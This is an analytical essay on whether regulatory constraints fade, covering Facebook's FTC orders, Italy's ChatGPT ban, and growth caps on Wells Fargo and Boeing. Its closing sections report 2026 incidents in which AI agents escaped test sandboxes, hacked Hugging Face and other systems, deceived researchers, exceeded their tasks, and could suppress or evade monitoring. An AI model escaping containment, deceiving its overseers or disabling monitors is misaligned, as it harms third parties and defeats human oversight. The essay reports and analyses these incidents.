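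The initial reaction also fits the expected-penalty calculation. Sites with small European audiences cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European audiences. The sites with small European audiences had less to gain from Europeans' data but faced the same maximum fine, because the GDPR bases the maximum on worldwide revenue.

Vendor use fell again when attention returned. It dropped by 7 per cent between August and October 2020, while the advertising industry was introducing a stricter consent standard, and by another 3.6 per cent around 1 April 2021, when the French regulator had said it would start enforcing its cookie rules. A faded constraint can therefore recover, at least partly, when a regulator sets a date and says exactly what it will check.

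### Facebook's two orders

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. The company settled without paying a fine, and the consent order became final in August 2012. The 20-year order required Facebook to describe its privacy settings truthfully, get users' consent before overriding them and run a privacy programme that an outside assessor would review every two years.

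According to a complaint the government filed in 2019, the first breach came about four months later, when Facebook removed a notice telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data, even though the apps kept collecting it. A personality quiz gathered information on up to 87 million people this way, and its developer passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, but in 2017 its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported the story.

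In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had obtained and about 3 per cent of the company's revenue between 2012 and 2018. A new 20-year order, which a court approved in April 2020, created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter.

In May 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of further violations. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC alleged that some app developers had kept receiving users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off any app that a person hadn't used for 90 days. It also alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger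 Kids app.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023), the FTC proposed a complete ban on Meta making money from the data of users under 18. Before launching any new product, Meta would also have needed the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy programme fully complied. Some people want a similar condition for AI developers, who would have to prove their safeguards before a release.

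These accusations are little evidence of whether the effect of the $5 billion penalty wore off, because much of the conduct came before the 2020 order. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the proposal, noted that Facebook had corrected the claims about Messenger Kids before that order. He also doubted that the alleged violations were related closely enough to a ban on profiting from minors' data, according to MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data*. The assessor's findings are more relevant because they cover the programme the 2020 order required, but the FTC redacted much of the public version.

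Meta has been disputing who may change the order ever since. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued its constitutional objections, Fortune (2024) reported. Meta had also gone to Timothy Kelly, the judge who approved the 2020 settlement, but he ruled that he no longer had authority over it. In May 2025 the appeals court decided that he still had authority, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

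The change of administration did not end the dispute. In April 2026 the government was still defending the FTC's power to reopen the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November, three and a half years after the FTC proposed the new restrictions, the parties were still arguing about which body could impose them. Meta's lawyer argued that the court alone controls the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

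### Did the first order deter Facebook?

The 2012 order gave the FTC far more power to demand $5 billion later. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties for breaking an order, and by 2019 these came to more than $40,000 per violation.

There is much less evidence that the order changed what Facebook did. If the 2019 complaint is right, the company violated the order too soon for a fading constraint to explain it. The order greatly increased the possible penalty, but for more than five years the main routine check came from an assessor that Facebook hired and paid, so the company had little reason to think a penalty was likely. Orders without fines had no detectable effect on the paper mills either. Facebook might have treated its users even worse without the order, but nobody can observe that.

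The order's length did matter, because a long order preserves the enforcer's power to punish until its attention returns. A five-year order would have expired in August 2017, seven months before the Cambridge Analytica reports, and anything Facebook did after it expired would have counted as a first offence again.

Other enforcers have also continued to pursue Meta over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states, mainly over harm to children. It included about $459 million for claims tied to the scandal, according to the law firm Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Two months later a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its privacy practices, including after the scandal, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*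 reported.

That award may shrink on appeal, and penalties this late probably deter less than their size suggests. If Facebook had foreseen in 2014 that it would owe $25 billion in 2026, and had discounted future costs at 10 per cent a year, it would have treated the debt as equivalent to about $8 billion in 2014. The figure would have been lower still if the company had thought such a judgment unlikely.

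Outsiders can easily confirm payments and board committees, but they still depend on an assessor to learn where users' data went. PwC's report shows that such an assessment can be of little use. Under the 2026 settlement, Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together, and the auditor publishes summaries of its reports. This should make a later lapse harder to hide, but the settlement covers children's safety in the participating states, not Meta's handling of data in general.

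### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some customers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. OpenAI had made its privacy policy and an opt-out form easier to find, and had added a form for people in the EU who didn't want it to train models on their data, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It had also started asking Italian users to confirm their age.

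One of the Garante's demands fell due only after ChatGPT was back in service. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the main Italian media explaining how ChatGPT used people's data. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried it out, according to a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). OpenAI contested the Garante's findings. If this finding was correct, OpenAI met the conditions for reopening but neglected a duty due about two weeks later, after the Garante had given up its strongest leverage by lifting the ban.

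In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on television, on radio, on the internet and in newspapers. It cited OpenAI for not running the earlier campaign, not reporting the data breach to the regulator, lacking age checks, having an inadequate privacy policy and training on personal data without an established legal basis.

The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU normally answers to that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI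 had completed before that date. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision when the Irish base was recognised.

PPC Land (2026) reported that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, stressed that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI set up the Irish company six days before the ban, so it can't have been responding to the ban. Still, an AI developer facing a slow case from a national regulator could conclude from the result that moving its legal base may end the case.

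Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's fine against OpenAI as the only one in Europe against generative AI under the GDPR. It also notes that the Garante removed the decision from its website after the court suspended it. The removal made it harder to get a public account of the findings. The Irish regulator may still be able to use some of the evidence, because the Garante and several other authorities had sent it their files on OpenAI.

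None of this shows whether the changes of April 2023 lasted. The Garante's decision concerned violations before February 2024, and the court did not examine the facts. Anyone can open ChatGPT and check whether the privacy notice and the opt-out are still there, but only OpenAI, or an inspector with access to its training data, can tell whether the company leaves out the data of people who object. The visible changes are also the easiest to maintain, so their survival would be weak evidence of lasting caution.

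### The FTC's turn to AI companies

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked how the company used personal data, how it had handled the March bug, and what complaints it had received about ChatGPT making false statements about people. As far as is publicly known, the inquiry never led to charges or a settlement. The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers, covered in a later section, is separate and wider.

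The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI but no change in conduct, so there is no promise to check. The inquiry may have made OpenAI more careful while its lawyers were preparing the answers. But the FTC rarely announces that it has closed an investigation, so researchers can't date the end of this one and measure what happened afterwards.

The order against Rytr, a small company that sells AI writing tools, did restrict a product. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of offering a tool that generated false and deceptive customer reviews. The consent order that followed barred the company from providing such a service.

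The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr on 22 December 2025. Only two of the commission's five seats were filled, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). The two commissioners concluded that the original complaint had not established a violation. Inside Privacy reports that they also found the order did nothing for consumers and burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, under which the FTC was to review all its final orders. Rytr agreed to the cancellation. The order had been in force for about a year of the 20 that FTC orders normally last.

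The enforcer had changed its mind, as the Justice Department did when it abandoned the police decrees in 2025. Andrew Ferguson, the chair who cancelled the order, had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024. The public can easily check whether Rytr sells a review generator again, but selling one would no longer break any order.

The FTC's reasoning probably matters more to frontier AI developers than the fate of a small company's product. The commissioners said that the FTC can't condemn a technology just because people might misuse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Many worries about advanced models concern potential misuse, so developers have reason to expect less FTC enforcement over it, at least until the commission's majority changes. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to deceive people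 and cause actual harm.

The FTC could easily cancel Rytr's order because it was the agency's own. But a court had the final say on ending TikTok's earlier consent decree with the FTC, as with Baltimore's police decree. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported in September that a judge had refused to approve a settlement between the FTC and TikTok that would have ended the decree.

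The Meta dispute depends on the same distinction. If Meta persuades the judge that his court alone controls the 2020 settlement, the FTC will find it harder to add restrictions when it discovers new problems. But a future FTC that is friendlier to Meta should also find it harder to drop the existing ones. An agency that can update a settlement's terms on its own can also cancel them. This trade-off is sharper in settlements with AI developers, because the technology changes so quickly that the terms may need updating within a year or two.

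## Growth caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing

Facebook kept growing while, according to the government, it was breaking its privacy order, but regulators limited growth at Wells Fargo and Boeing. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had fixed its management. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put a similar limit on Boeing's output of 737 MAX airliners. These conditional caps, which are limits on growth or output that end only when the company meets stated conditions, are the closest precedents for a legal limit on how fast an AI developer may scale. Fines lose their effect as companies stop expecting another one, but Wells Fargo and Boeing could not expand until their regulators agreed.

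### What Wells Fargo had done

Wells Fargo pushed its branch staff to sell customers as many products as possible, and the average retail customer ended up with almost six. To meet their targets, employees opened roughly 3.5 million accounts that nobody had asked for, according to Banking Dive. In September 2016, two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney announced penalties totalling $185 million. It then emerged that the bank had also charged customers for car insurance they didn't need and illegally repossessed soldiers' cars, according to *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee.

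Between 2013 and 2017, the Federal Reserve sent Wells Fargo private letters telling it to fix its poor risk management. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's majority staff, describes this effort as unsuccessful. The bank could ignore the letters and keep growing.

### How the cap worked

The Fed imposed the cap on 2 February 2018, Janet Yellen's last business day as chair (Wieczner 2018, *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*). The cap limited Wells Fargo's total assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. It applied to the average over two quarters, so the bank couldn't comply by shrinking only on reporting dates, the way some US counties cleaned their air only on monitored days.

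The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit two plans, one for better oversight by its board of directors and one for managing risk. Once the Fed had accepted both in writing, the bank had to carry them out and pay for an independent review by experts acceptable to the Fed. The review had to confirm the improvements to the Fed's satisfaction. The order set no expiry date, and the growth cap would end only when the Fed notified the bank in writing that it had met every condition.

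It also required a second independent review, once the changes had become part of the bank's normal routine, to check that they worked and would last. The cap could end before this review, but the rest of the order had to stay in place at least until the review was done.

The deadline for the first review was 30 September 2018, so the bank might have hoped to be free of the cap within a year. Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident it would satisfy the order. It expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Oman Observer, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal*, 2018). Even the higher figure was less than 2 per cent of its 2017 profit (Los Angeles Times, *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses*, 2018).

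A cap with a modest annual cost can still be a strong incentive, because the company pays that cost every year until it reforms. Suppose reform costs C, the cap costs v a year, and the company discounts future costs at a rate r. Putting off reform for a year saves rC but costs v, so the company should reform at once if

v > rC

With v at $350 million and r at 10 per cent, Wells Fargo should have reformed immediately unless reform cost more than $3.5 billion.

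A fixed cap also tends to become more restrictive over time. If the bank's assets would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year, the cap held them about 4 per cent below that path after one year and 25 per cent below by mid-2025.

### Seven years at the same size

Wells Fargo did not reform promptly. In March 2020, House Democrats and Republicans published separate staff reports that blamed different regulators for the scandal but agreed about the bank's response. The Democratic staff found that the bank had repeatedly sent the Fed materially incomplete plans, despite consistent feedback. The Republican staff said that its submissions to regulators typically amounted to "a plan for a plan", and that it was no closer to complying when its chief executive, Timothy Sloan, resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016.

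The majority staff also found that the bank's leaders had focused on getting the cap lifted rather than on fixing the weaknesses that had led to it. Any company under a conditional cap will be tempted to do the same. Wells Fargo gained nothing by it, because the Fed kept rejecting its plans.

The cap limited the bank's size but didn't directly stop it from mistreating customers. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2020, the committee's chair said a regulator knew of dozens of cases at Wells Fargo that each involved more than 50,000 customers or accounts due compensation, or more than $10 million in harm. Some of that harm may have predated the cap.

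By 2025, nine years after the fake-accounts scandal, Wells Fargo still couldn't grow. The Fed could keep up the pressure without detecting a new violation or winning a case. The bank reported its assets every quarter, and the cap stayed in place unless the Fed acted to lift it. Paper mills could wonder whether their regulator had lost interest, but a loss of interest at the Fed would have hurt Wells Fargo, since nobody would have approved its release from the cap. The bank therefore had its own reason to keep the Fed's attention on the case.

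This depends on limiting something as easy to count as assets or aircraft, which may be a problem for the proposed court orders to halt AI training discussed in a later section. Wells Fargo is also better evidence of what happens when the public stops paying attention than when a regulator is absent, because the Fed supervises large banks continuously.

### Release

The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's growth cap on 3 June 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. It had reviewed the outside assessment and done its own. The remaining requirements ended nine months later, when the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the bank had completed both independent reviews and met every condition.

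The cap probably contributed to the reforms, since the Fed's earlier letters had achieved little. But the bank also replaced its chief executive and much of its board during those years, and it was under orders from two other regulators, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the cap caused.

Wells Fargo celebrated the cap's removal by giving each of its 215,000 full-time employees $2,000, according to Particle.news' *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*. That comes to $430 million, more than the bank had expected the cap to cost in its first year. The bank planned to expand in credit cards and wealth management, according to McGraw Hill's *After the Scandal* (2025). Analysts also expected it to seek more commercial deposits and do more trading, both of which it had made plans in 2018 to cut back.

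It is not yet clear whether the reforms will last. Neither the cap nor the order has required them since March 2026, and risk managers cost money every year. Any fading like that seen after tax audits and police decrees would begin now.

### The limit on 737 MAX production

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On 24 January it approved an inspection process for returning them to service, but the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not allow the company to increase MAX production or add production lines until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. This limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month, down from a brief peak of more than 50 before two MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

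A six-week FAA audit then found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan. Boeing promised clearer work instructions, better training, closer supervision of suppliers, more internal audits and a stronger system for employees to report hazards. Senior FAA officials met the company every week to review its performance metrics, as the FAA (2024) announced in May. In its announcements, the agency didn't specify what figures Boeing would have to reach, so it had more discretion over lifting the cap than the Fed's order suggested the Fed had with Wells Fargo.

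Boeing was still building production back up after a strike in December 2024, so it would probably have made fewer than 38 planes a month for part of that year even without the limit.

The first increase, to 42 planes a month, came in October 2025, 21 months after the FAA set the limit. In May 2026 Boeing passed the agency's final review for 47 a month, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing had tested its production system at the higher rate before that review, and FAA inspectors examined the production lines. Boeing then expected to need a few months to reach 47 consistently. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said it will raise monthly production in steps of five planes, about six months apart.

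Boeing planned to raise 737 production to 52 a month in early 2027, according to Shafaqna's *Boeing's new step to boost production* (2026). The extra planes would come partly from a new line in Everett, Washington. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported on 23 November that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from the new line or speed up production.

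Journalists disagree about whether the cap still exists. AviationPros reported that the FAA lifted it in October 2025, but the following May, The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as capped at 42. In practice, Boeing was still going through an FAA review before each increase nearly three years after the accident.

The limit may also have changed how Boeing plans to grow. Ortberg told investors that the company had added a line elsewhere because its main 737 factory could not make 57 planes a month with its current safety and quality processes. He had an interest in reassuring them, but adding a line costs more than speeding up the existing ones.

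### Boeing's promise to prosecutors

The Justice Department had tried a different approach after the two crashes, which killed 346 people. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about a flight-control system linked to both. It immediately suspended the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a case if the company keeps certain promises for a set period. Boeing agreed to pay penalties and compensation and to take steps to comply with anti-fraud laws.

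The three years were due to end on 7 January 2024, two days after the panel blew out. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises. But a badly fitted panel is better evidence of poor manufacturing than of fraud, so the accident alone can't show that Boeing had gone back to deceiving the FAA.

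Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. After President Trump took office in 2025, the Justice Department stopped asking for a guilty plea (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Under a new agreement, Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

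Boeing would have stayed at 38 planes a month if the FAA had done nothing after January 2024, but it would have been close to having the charge dropped if prosecutors had done nothing. To punish a breach, prosecutors had to notice it, revive a years-old case and accept the risk of losing at trial. They later gave that risk as a reason for settling, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026).

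A judge's approval had protected Baltimore's police decree from a change of administration, but it didn't protect the Boeing case. Judge O'Connor found that he couldn't block the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

### Objections to growth caps

A cap can stay in place after it is no longer needed. The two House reports suggest that the cap on Wells Fargo was still justified in 2020, but outsiders can't tell whether it was over the next five years, because the Fed keeps its bank examinations confidential. The cap's design made it more likely to last too long, because the limit stayed the same until the bank had met every condition, unless the Fed chose to approve growth above it. The FAA's gradual increases reduce this problem by restoring part of the lost output at each step, and they let the agency see how the factory performs at 42 planes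 a month before it allows 47.

Caps can also hurt customers. The Federal Reserve tried to limit this at Wells Fargo by letting the bank keep taking deposits and making consumer loans, according to its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). The bank planned to make room under the cap by cutting corporate deposits and trading assets, so the burden probably fell more on businesses, which could take their money to another bank.

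Airlines had fewer alternatives. By May 2026, a new customer for the 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s for delivery. The limit explains only a small part of that wait. Making 38 planes a month instead of 47 for two years means 216 fewer planes, or less than five months of production at the higher rate. Even this estimate assumes that Boeing could have safely made 47 a month in 2024, which is doubtful.

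The strongest objection is that a government may lift a cap for political reasons. The Fed lifted Wells Fargo's cap less than five months after Trump returned to office. Days later, House Financial Services Committee Democrats published a letter to the Fed listing more recent cases against the bank, including one over fraud on the payment network Zelle. But the cap had survived two changes of president, the Fed kept the rest of the order in force for another nine months, and Particle.news reports that the Fed's board voted unanimously to lift the cap. A political favour is possible, but these facts better fit a decision on the merits.

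The FAA is easier for a president to influence, and the Trump administration has made purchases of Boeing aircraft a prominent part of its trade agreements, so it benefits when Boeing can build more planes. The increases have been small and well spaced, and the FAA was still auditing the new line in November 2026, which suggests its inspectors have kept some control. But outsiders don't know what quality figures the FAA required, so they can't tell whether Boeing earned each increase.

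## The 2026 investigations, lawsuits and pauses at AI developers

No court or regulator appears to have limited an AI developer's growth by the end of November 2026 as the Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's. But at least ten states sued OpenAI during the year, and Florida, Arkansas and a group of nonprofits asked courts to restrict the development of new models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also paused some of their work that summer after their models broke into other organisations' computers. These pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them.

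### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The first notable change of 2026 came on 24 February, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

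No enforcer had required the pledge, so its removal isn't evidence of how long a lawsuit's effect lasts. The removal fits the earlier point about competition, since Anthropic gave up the promise for the situation in which rivals made it hardest to keep. But the company paused some of its work six months later, so the wording of a pledge may be a poor guide to what a company will do after a serious incident.

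### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, running code and using other tools on their own, and were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. OpenAI later reported that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

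OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved, which it had never intended to release. The agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI described its first pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed this work to resume case by case. For two weeks, it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its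 post *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's own risk framework. It cited no legal reasons. The pause was partial, as smaller training runs continued throughout.

Some of the new safeguards will keep costing money. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company could therefore free a lot of computing power at any time by monitoring less.

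Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. On 25 September, OpenAI reported that it was still pausing all training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of them with tools.

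Days later it emerged that OpenAI had also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

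Neither restriction lasted long. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured internal services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors.

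The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

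OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the planned release of the abandoned model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this is the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It also reports a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, along with wider monitoring and stricter filters. OpenAI said the model follows directions more closely when it writes slides and spreadsheets, but that is weak evidence on whether it stays within its authorisation when it works alone.

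### Florida's request for a court-ordered halt

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident. The suit arose from a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. The state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reported that OpenAI has said ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime.

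On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction while the case continues. It would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, collecting young children's data without notice, calling the product safe or accurate, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

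Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings against it, including Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could keep control of them. The motion reads, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," comparing OpenAI to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

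This comparison makes some sense, because a company that fears its own future temptation can benefit from a restraint it can't remove. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training and would resume only when confident of its safeguards, but a company can lift that kind of pause whenever it likes. Training resumed three days after Florida filed the motion.

OpenAI also argued that rules should cover the whole industry. If a court stopped only OpenAI, its rivals could take its customers and perhaps train equally dangerous models. That is a good argument for industry-wide rules but a weaker defence in a lawsuit, because a business normally can't excuse a hazard on the grounds that its competitors create the same one.

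A Florida order might apply only within the state, and OpenAI can train its models elsewhere. The state law that the motion cites provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

The order would work as a conditional cap, since development could restart once an independent party approved. But "developing a model" is harder to define than a bank's assets, and could mean anything from months of training to a small adjustment of an existing model. A court would have to decide which of these needed approval and who was qualified to give it. It would also need a way to detect violations, which could be hard from outside, as OpenAI's unannounced return to training in October shows.

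The only reported ruling in the case so far is about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The request for an injunction was still pending on 12 November.

### Eight more states, and California

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their state courts under consumer-protection laws. They claim that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. TheWrap reports that Arkansas also asked the court to restrict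 advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until further safeguards are in place. There are no reported rulings on these requests.

OpenAI may have changed some of the conduct before the states sued. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all of the allegations may date from before then, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. If a court later orders similar protections, anyone who simply compares ChatGPT before and after the lawsuits would credit the states with changes that OpenAI had already made.

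California's lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face incident itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint alleges that before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control.

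The state's first claim, under its Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI made misleading statements and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Its second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe tests outweighs their social value. The second claim matters for AI safety because it concerns danger created during testing, before any customer has used the model.

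California is seeking injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities named so far. The court could count many more violations if it treated each misleading statement separately. But unless the total is vastly higher, an injunction would be a much greater threat than the penalties to a company seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

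OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In response, Bonta cited OpenAI's early-October disclosure, made about when training resumed, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

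### The nonprofits' lawsuit and the federal government

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs, who announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026), are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, The Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer group Public Citizen. They make the same two kinds of claim as California, and cite past escapes by AI agents and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times).

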